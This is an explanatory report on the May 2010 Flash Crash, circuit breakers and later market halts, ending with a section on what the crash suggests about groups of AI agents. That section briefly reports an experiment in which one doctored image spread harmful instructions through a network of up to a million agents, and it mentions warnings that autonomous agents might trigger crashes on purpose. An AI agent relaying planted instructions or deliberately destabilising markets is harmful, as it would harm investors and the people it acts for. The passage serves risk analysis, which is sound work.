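On one reading, the late reports helped to cause the crash. Market makers' programs could not determine which price was right, so they withdrew from the market. The halt in the E-mini then led the firms with late reports to pause too, which stopped the confusing prices, and the market makers came back. Aldrich and his co-authors suggest that, in that case, the halt was necessary but not sufficient for the recovery, because the market also needed a price feed free of late reports.

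On the other reading, the late reports were only a symptom of how fast trading was. Some firms fell behind with their reporting, and the halt gave them time to catch up. The price would have taken much the same path if every report had been on time.

The steep fall was already under way when the late reports began, so they cannot have started it. Marking them as late cannot have started the recovery either, because the marking came about half a minute after prices turned. The argument for a causal link therefore rests on a five-second gap in the reports, and the feed still carried unmarked late reports for some of the time after that gap.

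It also requires fast traders to have relied on this feed. Schapiro said that high-frequency firms typically used direct data feeds from individual exchanges, which would not have included the late off-exchange reports. A firm might still have compared the two kinds of feed and stopped trading when they disagreed. Aldrich and his co-authors say that settling the matter would require knowing which feeds the programs used.

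Public data had other faults that afternoon. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) describes delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more in New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities. The delays began at 2:44 and lasted more than five minutes, well into the E-mini's recovery. Bad data evidently didn't prevent that recovery, although it may have kept buyers away from individual shares.

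Aldrich and his co-authors also report that the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after the halt. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' figures if it refers to the E-mini, which never again traded below 1,056. The claim fits SPY and the shares of large companies better, since all 30 shares in the Dow reached their lows after the halt began.

The halt may have done some harm. Until then, SPY orders on Nasdaq had been responding almost instantly to E-mini price changes. That response disappeared after the halt and did not return until about 2:55. Either the link between the two markets had failed under the volume of messages, or traders had chosen not to trade across them. Because the halt applied only to the E-mini, it may have made arbitrage harder when buyers were scarce in the stock market.

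The halt probably helped stop the fall in the E-mini. The price stopped falling there, new buy orders arrived during the pause, and the recovery continued while the Sell Algorithm was still selling. But a price that has dropped 5% in a few minutes attracts buyers anyway, so we can't be sure what would have happened without the halt. The halt more clearly failed to stop the fall in individual shares, since most of the trades that the exchanges later cancelled took place after E-mini trading had resumed.

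### Why the market-wide breakers did nothing

The United States already had circuit breakers that could stop trading in shares, options and share-index futures together. They date from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost almost 23% in one day. The next day, exchanges suspended trading in many shares, options and futures without coordinating. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

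The rules adopted in 1988 stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (roughly 12% at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 (roughly 20%). As the Dow rose, the same point drops became smaller percentage drops. Regulators shortened the halts in 1996 and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but even these turned out to be low.

Before 2010, the circuit breakers stopped the market on only one day, 27 October 1997. The Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., when it was down about 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. It fell about eight points a minute after the halt, compared with little more than one point a minute before it.

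Regulators and exchanges agreed that a 7% fall had not justified closing the market early. In 1998 they set much higher thresholds, which were still in force on 6 May 2010.

| Fall in the Dow | Time reached | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| 10% | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| 10% | After 2:30 p.m. | None |
| 20% | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two hours |
| 20% | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
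| 20% | After 2:00 p.m. | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Any time | Rest of the day |

At its lowest, the Dow was 9.16% below the previous close, about 90 points short of a 10% fall. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because after 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall could do so, and that was nearly 1,200 points further down. The rules were meant for a market that sinks over hours, and much of the day's loss, measured from the previous close, was no worse than on an ordinary bad day.

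Until January 2008, the futures exchange had a 5% limit on the E-mini's fall, which barred trades below that level for ten minutes. On 6 May 2010 the limit would have applied at roughly 1,106, about seven points below the price at 2:40. It might have stopped most of the E-mini's fall, though it would probably have pushed some of the selling into SPY and company shares. It would also have been a frequent nuisance, because the E-mini fell by more than 5% on 21 days in the 28 months after the exchange dropped the limit.

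### The slow mode in New York

The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard for individual shares, called the liquidity replenishment point. It generally took effect when a share's price fell by 1% to 3% within 30 seconds. The exchange then stopped automatic trading in that share, and the share's designated market maker looked for more buyers in a manual auction.

When the New York exchange slowed trading in a share, other venues could ignore its displayed bid because nobody could trade with it immediately, so sellers in a hurry went elsewhere. The slow mode could protect a share only on that exchange, which handled only about a quarter of the trading in its own listed companies.

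Defenders of the slow mode argue that it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Critics say it removed the New York exchange's bids when they were most needed. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) side with the critics in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?*. They report that Procter & Gamble entered slow mode at 2:45:52 and reached its low 83 seconds later. Accenture entered it at 2:46:10 and traded at one cent 104 seconds later. Those one-cent trades took place on other venues, since the exchanges cancelled no trades made on the New York exchange.

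In the same data, 3M's shares reached their low more than four minutes before they entered slow mode, so the slowdown cannot have caused that fall. Most of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York exchange. Slow mode may have made matters worse for some shares, but it was not the general cause of the missing bids.

Lee and colleagues also simulated three shares that each traded in two markets. When one market slowed down before the other, prices collapsed. When they moved the two slowdowns closer together, the separate shocks merged into one long period of instability. But they had programmed four of the simulated traders to start selling heavily as soon as the main market slowed, so they had partly built the harm from slowdowns into the model.

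Lee and colleagues got mixed results when they tested price limits. One share fell as low as $1 without a limit but no lower than $40.30 with a 10% limit. Another fell no lower than $52.70 without a limit but dropped to $30.70 with the 10% limit. The researchers favour a limit of 20% to 30%, arguing that a lower one takes effect needlessly and a higher one too late. The statistics for each version seem to come from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

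### The argument for acting at the exchange

If Stop Logic did stop the fall, it did so without solving the problems that defeated individual programs. An exchange can stop trading without knowing why the price is falling. Its halt applies to every trader at once, removes the advantage of selling first, and gives slower buyers time to arrive. These four claims are not equally strong.

An exchange can pause trading without knowing why the price is falling. If the cause turns out to be bad news, the price can resume its fall after five seconds and the exchange loses very little, whereas a firm that bought during the fall could lose much more. The 14 E-mini pauses from 2007 to 6 May 2010 would have stopped trading for less than two and a half minutes in total even if each had lasted ten seconds, the length used outside stock-market hours.

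But someone still has to choose the threshold, and the market-wide breakers show how hard that is. The 1997 thresholds halted trading on a day when most people thought it should have continued, and the higher ones that replaced them were not reached in 2010. Longer halts make such mistakes more harmful.

A rule inside a trading program can also trigger a pause without a diagnosis of the problem, as happened in share-trading programs on 6 May. But a pause in a market maker's program removes its bids while everyone else can keep selling, whereas a pause at the exchange stops the selling too.

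The five-second halt applied to everyone trading the E-mini, because all E-mini trading took place on one system, but traders could still sell SPY. In the share market, a halt on one exchange applied only to trading there. Five days after the crash, Schapiro told Congress that regulators were considering a brief pause that would stop trading in a share on all venues at once.

A pause rule written into every trading program could stop a similar amount of trading to the exchange's halt, but only if every program applied it at the same moment. Programs use different data feeds, so they might pause at different times, and the rule wouldn't cover trades made by hand. More than 4,500 accounts traded the E-mini in the half hour around the crash, and checking all their programs would be much harder than changing one matching engine.

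**A halt removes the advantage of selling first.** When the ten investors each sold 500 shares in continuous trading, the first got $20.00 a share and the last got $19.90. In an auction with the same buyers, all ten would get $19.90. If buyers for another 3,000 shares at $19.98 arrived during the pause, all ten would get $19.98.

A halt gives no protection before it begins, and traders who can see one coming have a reason to sell first. The faster fall after trading resumed in October 1997 could partly reflect a rush to sell before the market closed for the day. Stop Logic was harder to anticipate because it depended on stop-loss orders that other traders could not see. But it let traders cancel orders during the pause, so a nervous market maker could still withdraw its bids.

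This advantage is hardest to reproduce with a rule in every program. Suppose that 16 firms agree not to sell for five seconds after a sharp fall. If 15 keep the agreement, the other firm can sell to the best bids without competition. Each firm would profit from quietly removing the rule, especially if the others followed it faithfully. An exchange avoids this problem because it can stop matching everyone's orders.

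A halt gives slow buyers time to act, and on 6 May it gave them five seconds. That was enough for some new orders, but Schapiro wanted pauses long enough for people to assess the market and check their programs. The half-hour halt in 1997 showed that more time does not guarantee more buyers. Lee and colleagues similarly object that stopping trade only postpones the problem if there are still more sellers than buyers. Postponing helps when the shortage of buyers is temporary, as it turned out to be in the E-mini.

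A rule in the selling programs could give buyers the same time to respond without removing any bids from the market. If the Sell Algorithm had paused for a minute after each sharp fall, buyers would have had far longer than five seconds to respond to the largest order of the day. Its owner could have adopted that rule without anyone else's agreement.

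## How well have circuit breakers worked since?

In May 2010, no rule automatically halted trading in a single stock on every US venue when its price moved too far. Regulators and exchanges have since added one, along with other safeguards, and real panics have tested them. The safeguards have largely ended trades at absurd prices, but the evidence that a halt calms a falling market is weaker.

### The rules that followed the crash

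The exchanges and FINRA proposed a common trading pause less than two weeks after the crash. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010) told a Senate subcommittee that trading in an S&P 500 share would stop on all venues for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. The SEC approved the rule as a trial in June 2010, and the exchanges later extended it to other shares and to exchange-traded funds.

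This pause began only after somebody had traded at a bad price. One of its first uses, in June 2010, followed mistaken trades in Washington Post Company shares at about twice their proper price. Its replacement, limit up–limit down, bars such trades. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current version. Each share has a reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes, and trades must stay within a band around it. For the shares of large companies and the more heavily traded funds, the band is usually 5% either side. For most other shares above $3 it is 10%, and cheaper shares have wider bands. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

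Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, so its price bands are $23.75 and $26.25. Heavy selling uses up the bids until the lowest asking price falls to $23.75. A 15-second "limit state" then begins. Buyers can still buy at $23.75, but nobody can sell for less. If buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, trading stops for five minutes on every venue.

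The bands work much better against a sudden gap than against a steep slide, because the reference price follows the market down. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $94 over five minutes, its reference price is the average over that period, about $97, and its lower band is about $92, so trading continues. SPY fell by a little over 6% in the four and a half minutes before the E-mini's pause on 6 May 2010. Today's bands might not have stopped that fall, but they would have prevented almost all of the trades that the exchanges later cancelled.

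The exchanges also replaced the market-wide breakers, which had not triggered during the crash. The SEC approved the new rules in 2012, and they took effect in April 2013. They use the S&P 500 instead of the Dow and have lower thresholds. The table is based on NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Time reached | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
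| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. They apply to shares and options, and the CME stops its share-index futures at the same time.

Under these rules, trading would have stopped on 6 May 2010. A 7% fall corresponded to about 1,083 on the E-mini, which dropped from 1,113 at 2:40 p.m. to its low of 1,056. The halt would have come about halfway through that drop and would have covered SPY and company shares as well as the future.

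The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010. For most of the day, a market maker in a large company's shares now has to quote within 8% of the best price in the country. If the best bid is $40, the market maker must bid at least $36.80, so a one-cent bid no longer qualifies. The rule adds little depth to the market, since a bid for 100 shares is enough.

In the same month the SEC adopted the market access rule that Schapiro had described to the subcommittee as a proposal. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. Brokers now have to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit or look like mistakes.

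The rule did not prevent the losses at Knight Capital, a large broker, in August 2012. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it for inadequate checks. The rule would not have stopped the Sell Algorithm either, because it covers shares and not futures. Even a similar rule for futures would probably have let the program's orders through, since each was small and intentional.

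### How often trading stops now

The limit up–limit down bands caused 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 on an average trading day, up from 8,787 in 2024. Pauses were rare among the shares of large companies, with one every two or three days across roughly a thousand of these shares. Shares of smaller companies that were priced at $3 or more made up 41% of all securities but had about 65% of all pauses.

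Limit states were far more common, at 97,195, but only about 11% led to a pause. In the rest, someone accepted or withdrew the triggering quote within 15 seconds, so no halt was needed.

The first 15 minutes of trading make up about 4% of the day but had 17% of the pauses. Spreads are wide then because traders are still working out what overnight news means for prices. Some of the hardest tests of the rules have also come just after the opening.

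The LULD Plan Operating Committee, whose members represent the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the price bands needed no adjustment. Its figures are good evidence that the system runs smoothly, but they don't include what happened to prices after each pause, so they do little to show that it helps.

### August 2015: the funds stopped and the shares had not opened

On 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after several days of falls around the world. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the bands set off 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), which were halted more than three times each on average.

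The shares inside the funds were part of the problem. The New York exchange had its own safeguards for the opening, and nearly half of these shares had not started trading there when the market opened. Firms that normally buy a fund when it is cheaper than its holdings could not tell what those holdings were worth or sell them to protect themselves. Without these buyers, some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair at the time, as saying that some funds traded "at sharp discounts to their net-asset values".

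It resembles the second crisis of 6 May, when a fund traded at 15 cents while most of its shares were rising. The bands prevented a repeat of that, but they also stopped trading in some funds several times in one morning. A pause can't bring back a buyer who is waiting for a different market to open. Delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, though. InvestmentNews reports extreme price swings in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

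The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a halt. On the electronic exchange that lists most of these funds, the reopening auction must produce a price within a set range. If it can't, the exchange widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

### January 2016: China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7% it stopped for the rest of the day.

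The breaker closed the market on its first day and again on Thursday, 7 January, about half an hour after the opening. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that the index was down 7% just one minute after trading resumed from that morning's 5% halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), a Finnish research institute, the regulator said the mechanism had amplified volatility instead of achieving the expected effect. The Irish Times' *Less-than-stellar start for China's stock markets* (2016) adds that the regulator had found the negative effect larger than the advantages.

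The design made a rush to sell likely, because investors knew after the first halt that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

But investors had other reasons to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) mentions that a ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was about to expire. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Prices would probably have fallen without any breaker, though perhaps not by two points in a minute. Later research on that week's prices has not settled whether the breaker sped up the fall, and some of it finds no rush towards the thresholds.

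### The magnet effect

Economists call a rush to sell before a trading halt the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. A trader with a lot to sell normally spreads the sale out to get a better price. If a halt may come first, a trader who waits risks being unable to sell at all, and so sells more now. When many traders do this, prices become more volatile and the market is more likely to reach the threshold that triggers the halt.

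Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares and expects to lose five cents a share by selling over an hour, or 20 cents by selling at once. Selling at once costs an extra $1,500. If the fund thinks there is a 30% chance of a halt, and that the delay would cost it 60 cents a share, waiting has an expected cost of $1,800, so it is better to hurry. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is only $1,200 and the fund waits. Each fund that hurries pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely for the others.

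*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) describes another way a circuit breaker can lower prices. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares, which is fairly safe as long as they can sell whenever the price drops. They cannot sell during a halt, and the price might be much lower when trading resumes. They therefore have to repay their loans before the halt by selling shares to pessimistic investors, who will pay only a lower price.

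In this model, a breaker for falling prices lowers the share price and makes it more volatile even before the market comes near the threshold. It also makes the price more likely to fall to the threshold than it would be without a breaker. The model is less relevant to 6 May because its investors always agree on a price and can always find someone to trade with, so a halt has no problem to fix. If the fall comes from a temporary lack of buyers, the same rule has a benefit that the model leaves out.

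The magnet effect is hard to detect in real prices. Even if no one rushes to trade before a halt, a price that moves at random is more likely to reach the threshold the closer it gets. Researchers therefore have to show that prices move towards the threshold faster than they otherwise would, but market-wide halts are so rare that researchers have few cases to compare.

### March 2020

The US market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. These were their first halts since 1997.

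| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% threshold, so no day repeated what had happened in China. The halts did not turn prices around either, since the index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days. The pandemic was real news, and we would expect a fall that reflects real news to continue after a halt.

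A working group of exchanges and other firms studied the four days for the SEC and concluded in 2021 that the breakers had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed trading. It found little sign of a magnet effect. Its members had designed or operated the system they were judging. Four halts are also a small sample, and the one on 16 March hardly tests for a magnet effect, because it came one second after the opening and left no time for a rush in the day's regular share trading.

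The March 2020 halts showed that the United States can stop shares, options and index futures together and restart them in an orderly way. This was an improvement on the uncoordinated halts of October 1987, whatever effect the 2020 halts had on prices.

### Do pauses in single shares help?

Pauses in single shares are common enough to allow better tests. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order-book data to study the pauses introduced after May 2010. They compared changes in trading around a pause with changes in similar conditions without one, to separate the effect of the pause from that of the price move that triggered it.

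Circuit breakers have had mixed results. Pauses tended to break the price trend that triggered them, and they helped the market find a new price. But volatility and spreads were higher after a pause than they would otherwise have been. Hautsch and Horvath also found that people traded differently before a pause because they could see it coming.

How much this counts against pauses depends on the kind of fall. On an ordinary day, a wider spread makes trading more expensive for everyone afterwards, and the pause may not have prevented anything worse. In a cascade, breaking the trend matters far more than a few minutes of wide spreads. After the E-mini's five-second halt on 6 May, the spread was wide for about five minutes, but the price was rising. Most of the thousands of pauses each year happen outside cascades, so an average over all of them will understate the benefit of a pause during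 one.

### Nine simulated versions of 6 May

Lee and colleagues used simulations to try to approximate how 6 May would have gone under different rules. Besides slowdowns and price limits, they tested a cap on each trader's total position and replaced continuous trading with periodic auctions, which remove the advantage of speed.

The table gives their figures for the simulated index. The position limit was added to version 2, and versions 4 to 9 were variants of version 3.

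| Version | Rule tested | Largest sudden drop | Sudden drops of at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two markets slow down two minutes apart | 99% | 52 |
| 2 | They slow down one minute apart | 82% | 60 |
| 3 | Position limit for each trader | 86% | 58 |
| 4 | Periodic auctions | 44% | 12 |
| 5 | No new quotes during slowdowns | 80% | 43 |
| 6 | Price limit of 40% | 40% | 28 |
| 7 | Price limit of 30% | 43% | 23 |
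| 8 | Price limit of 20% | 20% | 12 |
| 9 | Price limit of 10% | 15% | 2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that position limits made the market less stable, but their evidence is poor. They also report that traders almost never reached the limits, so the limits cannot have had much effect, and the differences between versions 2 and 3 are more likely to be chance.

They also see no obvious benefit from periodic auctions. Their figures for the index do suggest some benefit, since it had about as many large drops with auctions as with a 20% price limit. But two of the three simulated shares still lost 98% of their value in one step with auctions, and each version seems to have been run only once. This evidence is too weak to rule periodic auctions in or out.

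Price limits clearly did best, but when the limit was 20% or 30%, some professional traders made money at the expense of market makers and of the agents that stood in for small investors. Lee and colleagues suggest that professionals can profit when a rule makes the next price movement easier to guess, and therefore recommend price limits only as a last resort.

The simulations also give a reason to prevent bad trades instead of cancelling them later. In version 2, the market makers earned about $8.2 million. Cancelling every trade at 60% or less of the opening price reduced that to about $2,300. A firm that expects such cancellations has little reason to bid in a crash.

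Lee and colleagues' most useful warning is about halts that begin at different times in different places. If trading slows in one of the shares that an arbitrage program needs to sell, the program may have to undo the completed part of its trade at a loss, and this risk drives arbitrageurs away. The researchers recommend that all exchanges slow down together or not at all. Their simulation didn't test a perfectly simultaneous slowdown, but the events of August 2015 support the warning, since the funds were trading while many of the shares they held were not.

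### October 2025: a market with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply within hours. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions forcibly closed in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It was the largest such total on record.

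Many of these traders had bought with borrowed money, and the exchange's program automatically sells a position bought this way before the trader's stake runs out. These forced sales set off further ones, as stop-loss orders did in 2010, except that traders can't cancel the forced sales.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on some others. Binance valued customers' collateral partly at prices from its own market, so the fall there led to more forced sales. It later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens.

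A halt across exchanges might have given arbitrageurs time to move money to Binance and buy the cheap tokens. A halt on Binance alone could have hurt traders with offsetting positions on two exchanges by freezing only one position. No halt would have removed the borrowing or the tariff news. The case is therefore better evidence for the danger of separate prices and automatic sales than for the value of a halt. Fixing the collateral price, which Binance could do by itself, dealt directly with one of the causes.

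### Trading through the night

US share exchanges have now created a thin market of their own. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and others were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026. Private venues already traded at night, but overnight trading made up only 0.8% of all share trading in the second quarter of 2026.

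Price limits are looser overnight than during the day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets 20% bands that stay fixed all night, measured from the closing price and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $40 and its last sale by 7:45 is at $42, it can fall to $32, which is 20% below $40, or rise to $50.40, which is 20% above $42. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price, so a $5 share can fall to $2.

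Reaching a price band during the night session does not cause a pause. The exchanges explain in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that a pause normally ends with an auction, and they expect too few traders at night for an auction to produce a good price. The exchange that lists a share can stop trading in it, but the share then stays closed until the night session ends. The reasoning is sound, and it shows that halts in general help only if buyers can arrive in time.

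Using data from Blue Ocean, a private venue for night trading, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect only about one security a day on average and none in the S&P 500. But Blue Ocean already rejected orders outside its own 20% bands, so the exchanges counted trades that reached 18% bands instead. The estimate also comes from a small market on mostly quiet nights.

The market-wide breakers do not operate at night, because they depend on the S&P 500 during regular hours. The exchanges did, however, extend the halt that follows a 20% fall. Under the old wording, it would have lasted only "for the remainder of the trading day", and a new night session could have begun at 9 p.m. MIAX Pearl (2026), one of the exchanges, explained in September that the halt would last until at least 4 a.m. It argued that investors needed the time to think and that large institutions were unlikely to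 be trading at night.

Another gap may remain between shares and futures. In 2020 the CME set an overnight limit of 7% on the E-mini's movement. With that limit and the new bands, bad news at midnight could leave the E-mini unable to trade any lower while SPY could still fall by up to 20%. Anyone who wanted to sell the index would then have to sell SPY or company shares, in a thin market and without the usual arbitrage. Lee and colleagues warned about this kind of unevenness, though both limits are so wide that only an extraordinary night would test them.

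The exchanges consider these rules temporary. They plan to study the first months of night trading and replace the fixed bands in 2027, probably with narrower ones that move with the price.

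## What does the crash show about groups of AI agents?

Several writers on AI safety treat the Flash Crash as an early warning about AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to act towards a goal with little supervision. The crash shows that automated systems can each work as intended and still cause serious harm together. But today's agents differ from the trading programs of 2010 in some ways that make a similar collapse less likely and others that make it more likely.

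### How writers on AI use the case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the crash in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Grossi (2016), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom as saying that an ordinary algorithm "does not care that we clasp our heads" at what it is doing. Grossi adds that an instruction can be sensible 99.9% of the time and catastrophic the rest of the time, without anyone intending harm.

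Bostrom's account fits the Sell Algorithm well, because the algorithm had no instruction for a day when volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. It fits the high-frequency traders less well. Bostrom describes them as withdrawing while prices fell, but Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the group's behaviour during the fall. Individual firms may still have stopped trading.

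In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) use the crash as an example of a feedback loop between agents. They argue that a system can pass every test when tested alone and still contribute to harm across a network, which is close to the idea of a locally rational rule. In their view, speed distinguishes flash crashes. They expect more instability of this kind as fast agents spread, because competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them.

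In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) imagine a market in which AI agents buy and sell services from one another. They call the 2010 crash a "critical cautionary tale" because a crash among agents could spill over into the human economy if the two were closely connected. They also write that automated algorithms "triggered" the collapse. That is defensible of the Sell Algorithm, but the passage is about high-frequency traders, and the evidence doesn't support the claim for them.

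*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that autonomous agents might set off a crash on purpose. The 2010 crash offers little support for this, since even Navinder Sarao, the spoofer, wanted only small price movements.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the new danger is large, fast feedback loops outside high-frequency trading. In its example, a seller cuts a price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to that seller all at once. The seller then reacts to the surge, and all the agents respond to that reaction. Suppose a hotel has 200 rooms and 10,000 agents try to book one within a minute. If the hotel's pricing program doubles the price, all 10,000 may leave for the next hotel, whose program then doubles its price too. This loop has the same structure as the loops of 6 May.

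### How today's agents differ

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules their developers had written in advance. A stop-loss order could not check whether a price of one cent made sense. Many of today's agents use large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. These agents can read the news, compare prices and consider why others might be selling. Such an agent could have noticed that the Vanguard fund was trading at 15 cents while most of the stocks it held were rising, and kept its shares in the fund or bought more.

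This ability would have helped less with the E-mini. Finding no bad news is only weak evidence that none exists. Also, the first popular explanation of the crash, a mistaken order in Procter & Gamble shares, was wrong, and agents that read the same wrong explanation could all make the same mistake.

The trading programs of 2010 affected one another only through orders and prices. AI agents can also send messages, which might let a market maker warn others that it is close to its inventory limit. But messages can also spread errors. Hammond and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably lose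 fewer facts.

Deliberate errors can spread too. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for example, it would take 20 steps to reach a million agents and only one more to reach two million.

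Rumours can also move simulated markets. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, in which language-model investors trade shares, read news and belong to a social network. Rumours and trust in dominant voices could lead these investors to behave irrationally as a group.

Another difference is that many agents run on the same few models. The programs of 2010 came from many firms and failed together because they met the same conditions. Agents that share a model may also interpret conditions in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many seemingly different agents, because leading models are so expensive to develop. They suggest using a wider variety of models and staggering updates so that agents don't all change at once.

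### Do language-model traders herd?

When language models have good information, they seem to trade more sensibly than people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which human traders typically produce bubbles, even though the asset's true value is known. In the single-model tests, 20 copies of one model traded with one another, each with the same prompt and the aim of maximising its own profit. None of the six models tested reliably produced large bubbles.

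These models' strategies also varied less than people's. That does little harm when everyone knows what the asset is worth, but buyers on 6 May did not know whether the price was wrong. When traders are that uncertain, a market needs some who want to buy when others want to sell.

Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, studied herding more directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their own private information instead of market trends. But explicit guidance to maximise profit could lead the models to herd when herding was the best strategy.

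Herding can be rational. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors decide in turn whether to buy it at a fixed price. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. If the first two investors follow favourable tips and buy, the third should buy even with an unfavourable tip, because two tips outweigh one. Everyone after the third should buy for the same reason. If the share is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips are both wrong and everyone buys. Adding more investors does not reduce that risk.

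In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic market with a working order book, where language models with different roles compete. The market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Lopez-Lira also argues that this kind of market can show how prompts make agents behave alike and affect market stability. The instructions people give their agents may therefore matter as much as the underlying model.

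### Measuring shared errors

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly different models behave. They separated each model's trading into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and the rest responds to other things, such as recent trends or analysts' opinions. If the second part is independent from one agent to the next, it mostly cancels out in a large group. If it is correlated, some of it always remains:

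Variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of the second part for a single agent, and ρ is the average correlation of that part between two agents. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second term stays the same.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the permanent term, ρσ², at 0.010. These estimates imply a correlation, ρ, of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

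| Number of agents | Variance if agents were independent | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

At this correlation, an unlimited number of agents would cancel out no more of this behaviour than about two independent agents would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

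The correlation was higher between more capable models. After accounting for capability, Ross and colleagues found that two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If this holds more widely, buying agents from several companies will give less protection than one might hope. The evidence is limited because the seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them.

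Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. The models' correlated behaviour did no visible harm while they had accurate information.

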